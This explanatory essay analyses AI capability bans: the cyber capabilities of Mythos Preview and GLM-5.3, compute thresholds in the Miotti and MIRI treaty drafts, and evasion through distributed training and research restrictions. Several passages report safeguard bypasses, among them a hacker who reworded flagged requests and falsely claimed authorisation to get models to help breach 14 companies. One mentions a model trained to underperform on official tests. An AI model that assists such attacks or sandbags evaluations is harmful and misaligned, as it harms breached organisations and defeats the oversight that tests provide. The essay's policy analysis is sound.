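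Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI put on general sale about two weeks later, was about three months ahead. Epoch AI attributes some sceptics' argument that the two models were equally good partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

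Mythos Preview's lead was clearest in exploiting known flaws. It is less certain whether the model was also much better at finding new ones. Glasswing's partners found a great many, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that several AI tools had reportedly already checked.

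If open-weight models trailed the trend by a steady five months or so, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of it, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview around April 2027. AISI had warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat a jump of this size. GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview less than five months after it appeared. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and released the weights after two weeks of safety testing with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

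Whether GLM-5.3 has matched Mythos Preview depends on the test. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Zhipu's own results, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a benchmark of known software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI suspects that the best models have little room left to improve on that benchmark. On a harder benchmark, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

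Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that Anthropic's tests placed GLM-5.3 near Mythos Preview at building exploits. Fasano and colleagues write that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of free models.

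Mythos Preview scores 165 on Epoch AI's index, five points above GLM-5.3, so "nearly matched" seems fair. The best closed models gained about two points a month between March and October, so a five-point gap equals two or three months of progress at that pace. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, may already have narrowed the gap.

Closed models have improved in the meantime. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had just solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which has no deliberately planted flaw.

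### Cheap models in real attacks

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how much GLM-5.3 could help an attacker with little skill. They had it attack the Firefox browser offline, using security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet sent to users. The model broke into all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing per version, and no company that hosted the model refused the work.

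The $1,000 covers only the final step. The researchers had already spent over $100,000 on preparation and early trials. Spending about the same amount on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. An amateur would therefore struggle to repeat the Firefox result from scratch, but a criminal group could do the preparation once and reuse it.

Criminals were interested in these models well before that. Hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

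Evidence of a broader rise in attacks came in the autumn. On 3 November, British officials said that software makers were finding far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

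The rise began soon after Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights, but the NCSC did not blame any one model. Resellers also provide access to closed models, so keeping weights secret would not have stopped all of these attacks. The agency added that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no ability beyond a typical attacker's. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. This harm is real, but smaller than that of the novel attacks a ban on hacking ability would presumably aim to prevent.

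### Whether withholding the model was pointless

Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restriction had already failed. Uren expects that anyone will be able to run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", and says governments should work on better security instead.

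Uren's main example is a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker gave vague instructions, and the models supplied most of the technical skill. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, insisted that the work was authorised, and carried on. Uren thinks a free model running on the hacker's own machine could now do the same job.

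The case is stronger evidence against safeguards than against withholding a model, because both models were sold to the public. Anthropic did not sell Mythos Preview this way, so someone like this hacker could not simply have signed up for it. A possession ban would go further, since a company that obeyed it would have no such model to rent out.

Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in the week of the announcement, by contrast welcomes the delay. It estimates that open models reproduce a closed lab's new capability after 6 to 18 months, and calls this gap "a total blessing" because society can watch the capability closely before everyone has it. It also says a published model on the scale of Mythos probably would not reach everyone at once, since running one might take about 100 H100s and cost around $10,000 a day, by its rough guess.

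The hardware argument has weakened. In November 2026, renting 100 H100s cost under $4,000 a day, and an attacker doesn't need to rent them, because hosting companies sell access to open-weight models by the token. But Uren's desktop does not exist yet. If the lag of 6 to 12 months for gaming cards also held for hacking, a model as good as Mythos Preview would fit on a gaming card between October 2026 and April 2027, but nobody has yet shown one that does.

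Anthropic's stated aim was only a head start, and it got about four and a half months before a nearly equal model was free to download. An attempt to keep the ability in a few hands permanently would have failed by then. Whether the head start was long enough depends on how much defenders repaired in that time.

### Why a ban could last longer or shorter than these delays

All these delays arose without any law against building or publishing the models. Zhipu could have kept GLM-5.3 closed, but chose to release it after two weeks. Competing companies have customers to win and rivals' results to aim for, and they can often distil a stronger model. A ban that the main developers obeyed would remove most of these incentives and opportunities. It would probably delay those same companies for longer than four to seven months, but there is no example from which to estimate how much longer.

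The comparisons also start too late, because they use the dates on which companies released their models. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not sell access to it until 16 April 2025, a four-month delay that is as long as Epoch AI's average lag. A company breaks a possession ban when it finishes training the model, so the leaders had probably held each new ability for longer than the published gaps suggest. However, the comparisons would miss a government or criminal group that secretly trained or stole a powerful model, so an ability could have spread sooner than they show.

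For a ban enforced through chips, the most important difference is between running a model and training one, which takes far more computation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs on a single gaming card, but Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A hidden cluster of eight H100s running at 40% of its rated speed would need about five and a half years to train it. The same cluster would need 58 years to train Kimi K2.5, a much stronger open-weight model from January 2026 that took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

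If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a one-year run on the hidden cluster could reproduce gpt-oss-20b about nine months after that model's release, and Kimi K2.5 after about 21 months. If it falls threefold a year, the waits are about 19 and 44 months. Someone who only wants to use these models can download them today. A ban that stopped developers from publishing weights could therefore keep a capability from small groups for considerably longer than the measured gaps, as long as nobody had published or leaked a model with that capability before the ban began.

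## Whether compute limits must keep tightening

As training gets cheaper, the compute limit that inspectors use to enforce a capability ban needs updating, even though the wording of the ban can stay the same. Suppose a treaty bans possession of any AI model able to design a new pathogen. Training such a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP when governments sign the treaty, which also forbids all training runs above 10²⁴. Once better methods have brought the requirement down to 10²³, a developer can build the forbidden model and stay well under the limit.

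A possession ban need not include a compute limit. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating images of child sexual abuse. Section 72 covers any program, electronic data or service made or adapted for that purpose, and its definition does not mention compute. The maximum sentence is five years. In late July 2026 the official text still marked the section as prospective, meaning it was not yet in force.

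According to the government's factsheet on the Act, offenders train off-the-shelf models further for this purpose. That takes little compute, so the offence never relied on training being expensive, and cheaper training will not make its wording out of date. Police will have to find the tools by ordinary investigation.

The same approach would work less well for a ban on, say, hacking ability. The British offence depends on what someone made the tool for, and according to the factsheet it will not criminalise AI developers. A developer may have a lawful purpose for a model that can break into networks. A criminal law can do a lot of good even if many offenders escape, but even one undetected model that can design a pathogen may be too many. A government worried about that would want to stop the training run before it finishes, which requires limits on compute and chips.

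### Two draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty that would forbid the development, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they take, so it restricts AI by capability as well as by compute.

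*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would restrict training rather than possession. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from inspectors, who would see the training code and data beforehand, and smaller runs would face no oversight. Any group of connected chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and almost no hobbyist owns that much hardware.

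MIRI puts the main limit slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them with published weights. MIRI thinks governments cannot stop people from using those models but can stop them from making large modifications.

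This difference between the drafts matters whenever a threshold is lowered. Under Miotti's treaty, a cut from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would make it illegal to possess models that people had trained or downloaded lawfully, and nobody could recall all the copies. Under MIRI's agreement, a cut would affect only future training. This is easier to enforce, but people could lawfully keep any model trained before the cut, even one that turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

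### Who can change the limits

Miotti's treaty requires its members to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the main threshold. It describes the thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and states that better algorithms, and even new ways of prompting, will reduce the compute that dangerous systems need. The article on revisions does not specify how far the threshold should fall each year or how members should vote on it. Members would also negotiate to set up an international agency, which would then take over the adjustments.

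MIRI's approach is faster. The web version of If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lets the head of the treaty's technical staff change the compute thresholds and the chip limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. To last beyond thirty days, the change needs approval from a council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. If the council does not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. Amending the treaty's main articles is much harder, because any member can block an amendment by objecting.

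The version in MIRI's paper keeps the thirty-day power but replaces the council of 15 with one that initially has two members, the United States and China. Each has a veto, so if either objected to a lower threshold, the old one would return after thirty days.

The emergency power is well suited to a sudden breakthrough, but less so to a steady decline in the compute needed for a capability, because no single month looks like an emergency. If that compute falls tenfold a year, it drops by about 17% every thirty days, so officials would have to keep asking for cuts to the limit that each seem small. Each cut would also forbid some training that was lawful the month before, which gives the affected companies a reason to lobby against it.

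MIRI cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. The comparison holds only in part, because a 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy in any year, while the model that can be trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gets more capable each year.

### How far the limits would have to fall

A compute threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability has to fall each year by the same factor, *a*, as the compute needed to reach that level.

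Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them five years. MIRI estimates two years because it assumes 50% of the rated speed and 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip does twice as fast as 16-bit. The table starts from the five-year figure and shows how long training the same capability would take if the compute required fell by a factor of 3 or 10 a year.

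| Years after signing | Threshold at 3-fold a year (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Threshold at 10-fold a year (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months | 10²³ | 6 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months | 10²² | 18 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10 weeks | 10²¹ | 44 hours |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 3 weeks | 10²⁰ | 4 hours |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1 week | 10¹⁹ | 26 minutes |

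A single H100 could finish the last run in the tenfold column in about seven hours. At that rate, the main threshold reaches 10²² FLOP after two years. MIRI's draft requires no report for runs below that level, so the reporting threshold would have to come down as well.

Even the five years in the top row overstate the protection, because a violator can wait for better methods before starting to train. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, the quickest plan is to wait about 13 months and then train for 5 months, or a year and a half in total. If it falls threefold each year, the quickest plan takes about two and a half years.

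The chip limit has the same problem. To keep this capability five years away from anyone with an unmonitored cluster, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year of threefold gains, and below a single chip after two and a half years. With tenfold gains, it would fall below one chip in about 14 months. A regulator concerned only with runs that could finish within a year could leave the limit at 16 for about 18 months with threefold gains, but only 8 months with tenfold gains.

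Cheaper hardware adds to the difficulty. MIRI defines its limit in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip counts as several H100s and the limit needs no adjustment. But more people can afford that much capacity each year. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the capacity that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $68,000 in 2030, and the limit will apply to many small businesses and some enthusiasts.

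This assumes that the gains are steady and apply equally to runs of every size, which is doubtful. Measured progress on very small models has been much slower than tenfold a year, so the bottom right of the table is probably too pessimistic. Both treaties would restrict the main developers, and MIRI's would restrict research too, which should slow the gains. But even slow gains, if they continue, will eventually make a fixed threshold ineffective.

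### What tighter limits cost

The lower the threshold, the more harmless work it catches. Only two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP by 2017, but more than 200 had done so by the time the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* appeared. Each additional model a threshold covers creates work for its developer and the regulator. A threshold of 10¹⁹ FLOP would forbid Karpathy's $48 reproduction of GPT-2. It would also forbid the protein model AlphaFold, even by the lower of the two estimates of its training compute.

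MIRI's draft allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These would help, but the number of applicants would grow as the threshold fell. Each exemption would also permit a computation that could in principle produce the banned capability, so inspectors would have to check that it did not.

In *Small models, big threats*, the RAND researcher Puri (2026) tested whether a compute limit could separate harmful uses of AI from ordinary ones. Puri estimated the computing needed to repeat historical cases of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and fake images with small open models. Ten V100 chips, which by then cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for any one of them. Puri then measured five ordinary kinds of work, including protein-structure prediction, call-centre transcription and training a recommendation system,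 and each needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore have stopped the legitimate work first.

The study's numbers do not transfer directly to training limits, because it is mostly about running models and because fake images are a much smaller danger than engineered pathogens. But the same overlap will appear under training limits if a banned capability becomes as cheap to train as an ordinary research model.

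Lower thresholds also require inspectors to find smaller sites. MIRI thinks inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. It chose a limit of 16 chips partly because lower limits looked increasingly infeasible, though it says the limit might have to fall to 8. Scher, one of the draft's authors, has separately called a cluster of that size effectively undetectable.

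The number of places that need monitoring depends on how AI develops. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors might need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centres if everything goes well. But they think it more likely that much more computing will need monitoring over time.

Tighter limits would also affect people who own computing hardware. Under MIRI's draft, governments must update their registers of covered clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. A cloud company could comply with these rules, but they would be absurd for someone with a gaming computer. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring consumer hardware could infringe privacy, and that monitoring military data centres could create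 security risks. Some monitoring methods are more intrusive than others. A security camera can show that nobody has removed the chips, while re-running part of a computation to check what it was may expose the owner's code and data.

MIRI doubts that governments could monitor consumer computers, and says that doing so would be wrong even if it worked. It therefore cannot rely on lowering compute limits indefinitely. The research restrictions in its draft are meant to keep the limits from having to cover consumer computers.

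Chips that report their own location or use could make small clusters easier to police remotely. MIRI cites an estimate that developing versions secure enough to resist a government trying to cheat secretly would take two to five years. Existing chips would also need retrofitting, and inspectors would have to find them first.

### Splitting a run across small sites

A chip limit relies on the assumption that a large training run needs a large cluster. In ordinary training, each group of chips uses its own share of the data to calculate how the weights should change, and the groups combine their results before the next step. This requires exchanging a huge amount of data, so developers usually put the chips close together with very fast connections.

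Distributed training relaxes this requirement. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally, so an ordinary network connection may be enough. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a government might split a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. They think a state that wanted to cheat would do this even if it raised the cost of the run by 30%. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out reliably.

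The numbers are worse for a limit of 16 chips per cluster. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 50 such clusters running for a year at 40% of their rated speed, or 65 if splitting the work required 30% more computation. The chips would cost about $33 million at 2025 prices, which most governments could afford, and each cluster would use about as much power as 18 homes. However, nobody has shown that training works well across so many tiny sites, and the 30% figure is only illustrative.

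MIRI's draft makes this kind of splitting illegal. It counts chips as one cluster if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if the chips work on the same computation, even in different buildings. The difficulty is detecting that the sites are cooperating.

*The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper by Peter Barnett of MIRI, lists a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters among several possible responses. If each site has to hold its own copy of the model, the cap limits the model's size no matter how many sites take part. MIRI's paper already includes a cap of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, although the web version does not. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site at the cap could train a model of about 80 billion parameters without special memory-saving techniques.

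That would rule out a copy of the largest current models, but a memory cap also becomes less effective over time. Puri examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a modest benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some of these small models to the tests. Others probably learned from larger models. Even so, a cap that allows 80 billion parameters could soon permit capabilities that previously required several hundred billion.

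Barnett also suggests lowering the limit on cluster size, having internet providers look for suspicious traffic patterns, and asking intelligence agencies to find the operations directly. A competent violator might disguise the traffic. Intelligence work seems more promising, since dozens of sites need buildings, staff and spare parts, and anyone involved could reveal the operation.

Declared data centres are easier to control, because inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips so that text can pass through but the updates needed for training cannot. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Customers could still use existing models, but the owner would struggle to combine the groups for a large training run.

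### The point where lowering the limits stops working

According to *The Closing Window*, better algorithms create two problems for governments. A dangerous run on a monitored cluster may fit under the threshold, and governments can respond by lowering it. Dangerous runs may also become possible on unmonitored clusters, where a lower threshold helps only if inspectors also reach smaller clusters. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become infeasible at some point, such as when a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

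The paper puts no date on this, but a rough estimate is possible. If a gaming card has a fifth of an H100's rated speed and runs at 40% of that, it would perform about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP a year. A capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP would come within its reach after about seven and a half years if training efficiency improved threefold each year, or a little over three and a half years if it improved tenfold. These figures ignore the card's small memory, which would delay the violator, and improvements in gaming cards, which would help.

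Policing would probably fail well before almost anyone could break the ban with a gaming card, since inspectors already have no reliable way to find eight H100s. By then, criminal groups and small companies would have been able to break it for years.

Barnett also rates how easily governments could reverse each development. The spread of hardware and progress in distributed training would be difficult to reverse. Better algorithms would be almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. The creation of a dangerous model would also be almost impossible to reverse. Training produces many copies of the weights on different chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so a country that deleted its model could not prove that it had kept no copy.

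Lowering the compute threshold late is much less effective than lowering it early. If a developer has already lawfully trained a model with the banned capability under the old threshold, the new one will not remove that model. Governments would then have to monitor the chips that can run it, and a model that took 10,000 chips or more to train may run on a handful.

Barnett concludes that governments should act early because they will get no clear warning before time runs out. The proposals are fairly modest: track existing chips, encourage small users to rent computing from large data centres rather than buy chips, and develop ways to monitor what chips do. The argument for them doesn't depend on the exact rate of algorithmic progress. But the paper treats an early ban on training as far less burdensome than monitoring later, and it does little to weigh that advantage against what the world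 would lose by forbidding models that might have been harmless.

### A margin, a schedule or a test

Governments can avoid frequent changes by setting the threshold well below the compute that the dangerous capability needs. As with the initial cost of a capability, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the margin:

years before the threshold must fall = ln(margin) / ln(a)

The next table applies this to MIRI's limits, assuming they never change. The middle columns show when a developer could reach the capability in a declared run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last two show how soon a violator with 16 hidden H100s could finish by starting at the best moment.

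| Compute needed at signing (FLOP) | Years until a declared run is enough, at 3-fold | At 10-fold | Years until 16 hidden H100s could finish, at 3-fold | At 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.1 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 10²⁶ | 4.2 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 3.5 |

The threshold for declared runs fails first in every row, but that failure is less serious because inspectors approve those runs and can stop one that produces worrying results, which they can't do for the hidden cluster. Each tenfold increase in the margin adds only about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster, and it forbids much training that is harmless today. Nobody knows the true margin either, because the compute a capability needs becomes clear only after someone has built it.

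Regular reviews need a margin too, because the threshold goes out of date between meetings. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year and the conference reviews the threshold yearly, as in Miotti's treaty, it would have to set the threshold at a tenth of the current requirement to stay safe until the next meeting. An automatic yearly cut would at least put the burden on members who oppose lowering the threshold, because they would need a vote to stop the cut. But the conference would have to choose the rate in advance, and plausible estimates of the yearly fall range from twofold to fiftyfold.

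The European Union already has an adjustable threshold, although it serves a different purpose. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act's original figure. The developer may still build and sell the model, but must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft or attack. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold by delegated act, which doesn't require passing a new law. The count includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, which makes it harder for developers to stay under the threshold by moving work out of the main training run.

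A mistake in the EU threshold does fairly little harm. If it is too low, some developers do unnecessary paperwork, and if it is too high, some risky models don't get extra scrutiny. Under a ban, a threshold that is too low forbids useful work, and one that is too high lets someone build what the ban was meant to prevent. The two kinds of threshold may also need to move in opposite directions. A regulator interested in the most advanced models of the day can raise the threshold as leading companies use more compute, but one trying to hold back a fixed capability has to lower it.

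*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a compute threshold to pick out models for closer examination, and having a way to update it. It also discusses separate thresholds for different fields. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models in general but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. A ban could also set a separate limit for biological models, so that governments would not have to tighten limits on everything else when biological tools need less compute. But AlphaFold was trained with fewer than 10²³ operations, so even the lower threshold would not have covered it.

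A regulator that tests models for the banned capability itself does not need a compute threshold that keeps falling. But tests cannot reliably show that a model lacks an ability, and a violator will not submit a model for testing. A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on the official tests while keeping the harmful ability, so Puri thinks a regulator would need enough expert staff to keep revising its methods.

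Tests may be more useful for deciding when to lower a compute threshold. The web version of MIRI's treaty lets the agency test models from declared runs and use the results to revise its limits. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP began to do well on tests related to a banned ability, the agency would have reason to cut the threshold before anyone used the full 10²⁴. This would work better than a fixed schedule, because the cuts would follow measured progress instead of a guess made years earlier. But the agency would test only models from law-abiding developers, whom MIRI's paper restricts to approved techniques in runs of this size. A violator with a better method would get more capability from the same compute than the tests showed, so the threshold would still need a margin for undetected progress.

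## Whether the fall in cost can be slowed

If governments cannot keep lowering compute limits forever, a ban can last only if efficiency gains slow. Even a partial slowdown would help a lot, because the delay a ban provides is inversely proportional to ln(a), where a is the factor by which the compute needed for a capability falls each year. A fortyfold fall takes 1.6 years if a is 10, but 14 years if a is 1.3. Governments could try to lower a by forbidding the research that produces the gains, or by limiting the compute that researchers have for experiments.

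### What MIRI's draft would restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets compute thresholds and restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, if these would make models much more capable or "dramatically reduce" the compute they need. It also restricts research on training outside monitored data centres, on making AI chips, and on designing better ones. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

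A division of the treaty's technical agency would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under their government's monitoring, and the division could review it. Nobody could do prohibited work, and governments would also have to stop people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

The web version, from If Anyone Builds It, is broader. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes the models more capable or cheaper to develop, deploy or use. Those methods include ways of selecting and generating data. It also restricts research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It exempts prompting because prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged.

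To enforce all this, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them what is forbidden and punishes those who break the rules. Anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident could report it through a secure channel. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted topics, and the treaty's staff would track where those people work and, in the web version, their whereabouts. Auditors would work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Declared training runs may use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique in one would suggest to inspectors that somebody had done forbidden research.

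The chip provisions would lower h, but they matter less than the rules on algorithms. With a at 3, the cost of a capability falls from $100 million to $10,000 in about six years, or about eight if chips stop improving altogether.

### Precedents

MIRI's main precedent for restricting knowledge is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made all data on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel secret until officials released them. This "born secret" rule covers even ideas that private citizens develop on their own, and no court has settled whether the US constitution allows that. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

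The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies put a secrecy order on a patent application. The inventor gets no patent and may not publish or use the invention. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography alone. American export rules also classed cryptography as a military article until 1996, which held back private companies' development of it.

These laws show that a government can delay the spread of an idea, but they are weaker evidence that it can prevent a discovery. The Atomic Energy Act let American weapons scientists carry on working, and a secrecy order applies only once somebody has made the invention. Any delay was also temporary, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years after the Act and strong cryptography is now in every major web browser.

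Two of MIRI's other precedents come closer to what a ban would need. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. But the guidelines were voluntary, and most research in the field could continue. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so they would not sell their skills elsewhere. A similar scheme would suit AI researchers whose work a treaty had just made illegal, and it would probably cost far less than their employers pay them now.

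### How many people inspectors would have to watch

MIRI thinks the research rules are enforceable because few people can advance the frontier. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. The web version cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. According to *The Closing Window*, a government would also struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed because the group is so small.

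Looser definitions give much higher numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and MIRI estimates that between a few million and tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

The number of people whose work could weaken a possession ban is probably well above 150. Luan was talking about people who could lead a frontier project, but a ban on an existing capability weakens when anyone finds a cheaper way to reproduce it. The volunteers who keep cutting the cost of matching GPT-2 do not need a giant budget, and the academics who built RoseTTAFold did not work for a leading AI company. The estimate of 150 applies better to a capability that no one has built yet.

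MIRI also expects most researchers to obey, because they want a legal job and a good reputation. It suggests that governments start by restricting funding and publication, which seems the most promising part of the plan. Small groups depend heavily on published methods, as they did when DeepSeek explained how to train a reasoning model. A rule that stopped only such papers would raise these groups' costs even if some secret work continued.

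MIRI gives three reasons for accepting the drawbacks of such rules. First, the steady fall in the compute requirement would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. Second, sudden jumps are worse because they give little warning. According to a 2024 estimate that MIRI cites, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Third, a quite different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's. Humans learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that far more efficient methods exist.

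### What could go wrong with a research ban

MIRI itself calls restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". A ban on teaching and publishing ideas goes against the norms of science and may violate the constitution in the United States. A method that trains a hacking model with half the compute probably does the same for a translation model, so a government that only wanted to ban hacking ability would still have to restrict general research. Such restrictions are easier to defend if the danger is human extinction, as MIRI believes, than if it is more hacking.

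The boundary is also vague. Ten improvements that each cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 would together cut it about sixfold, though none is dramatic alone. The paper's wording might allow all ten. The web version would cover them, but it would also cover an engineer's attempt to make a customer-service chatbot cheaper to run. Exempting applications would only partly help, because a team working on medical images may discover a training method that works for everything. The treaty's staff could redraw the boundary as cases arose, which is sensible but would leave researchers unsure what will be legal next year.

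States could also undermine an agreement by signing and cheating, or by staying outside it. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and that a military which keeps inspectors out of its data centres will probably keep them out of its classified research too. This is a problem even if no secret programme exists, because rivals cannot confirm that. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies would notice a big project with many researchers and chips, but accepts that they might miss a few people exploring a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware.

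A research ban also has to work almost every time, because nobody can withdraw a published method. It would not affect ideas published before it began. Developers have not yet combined all of these ideas or tried them at scale, so the compute requirement would probably keep falling for some time even if everyone obeyed the ban.

MIRI concedes that tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argues that uncontrolled development of superintelligence could concentrate power much further. This argument, too, is weaker for a ban on one narrow ability.

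### Whether a limit on compute would slow discovery by itself

A government might avoid most of these problems if scarce compute slowed discovery without any rules on research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, present a model in which it does. They measure ability by the time horizon, a metric from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, as timed on humans, that it completes successfully half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has two equations:

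time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

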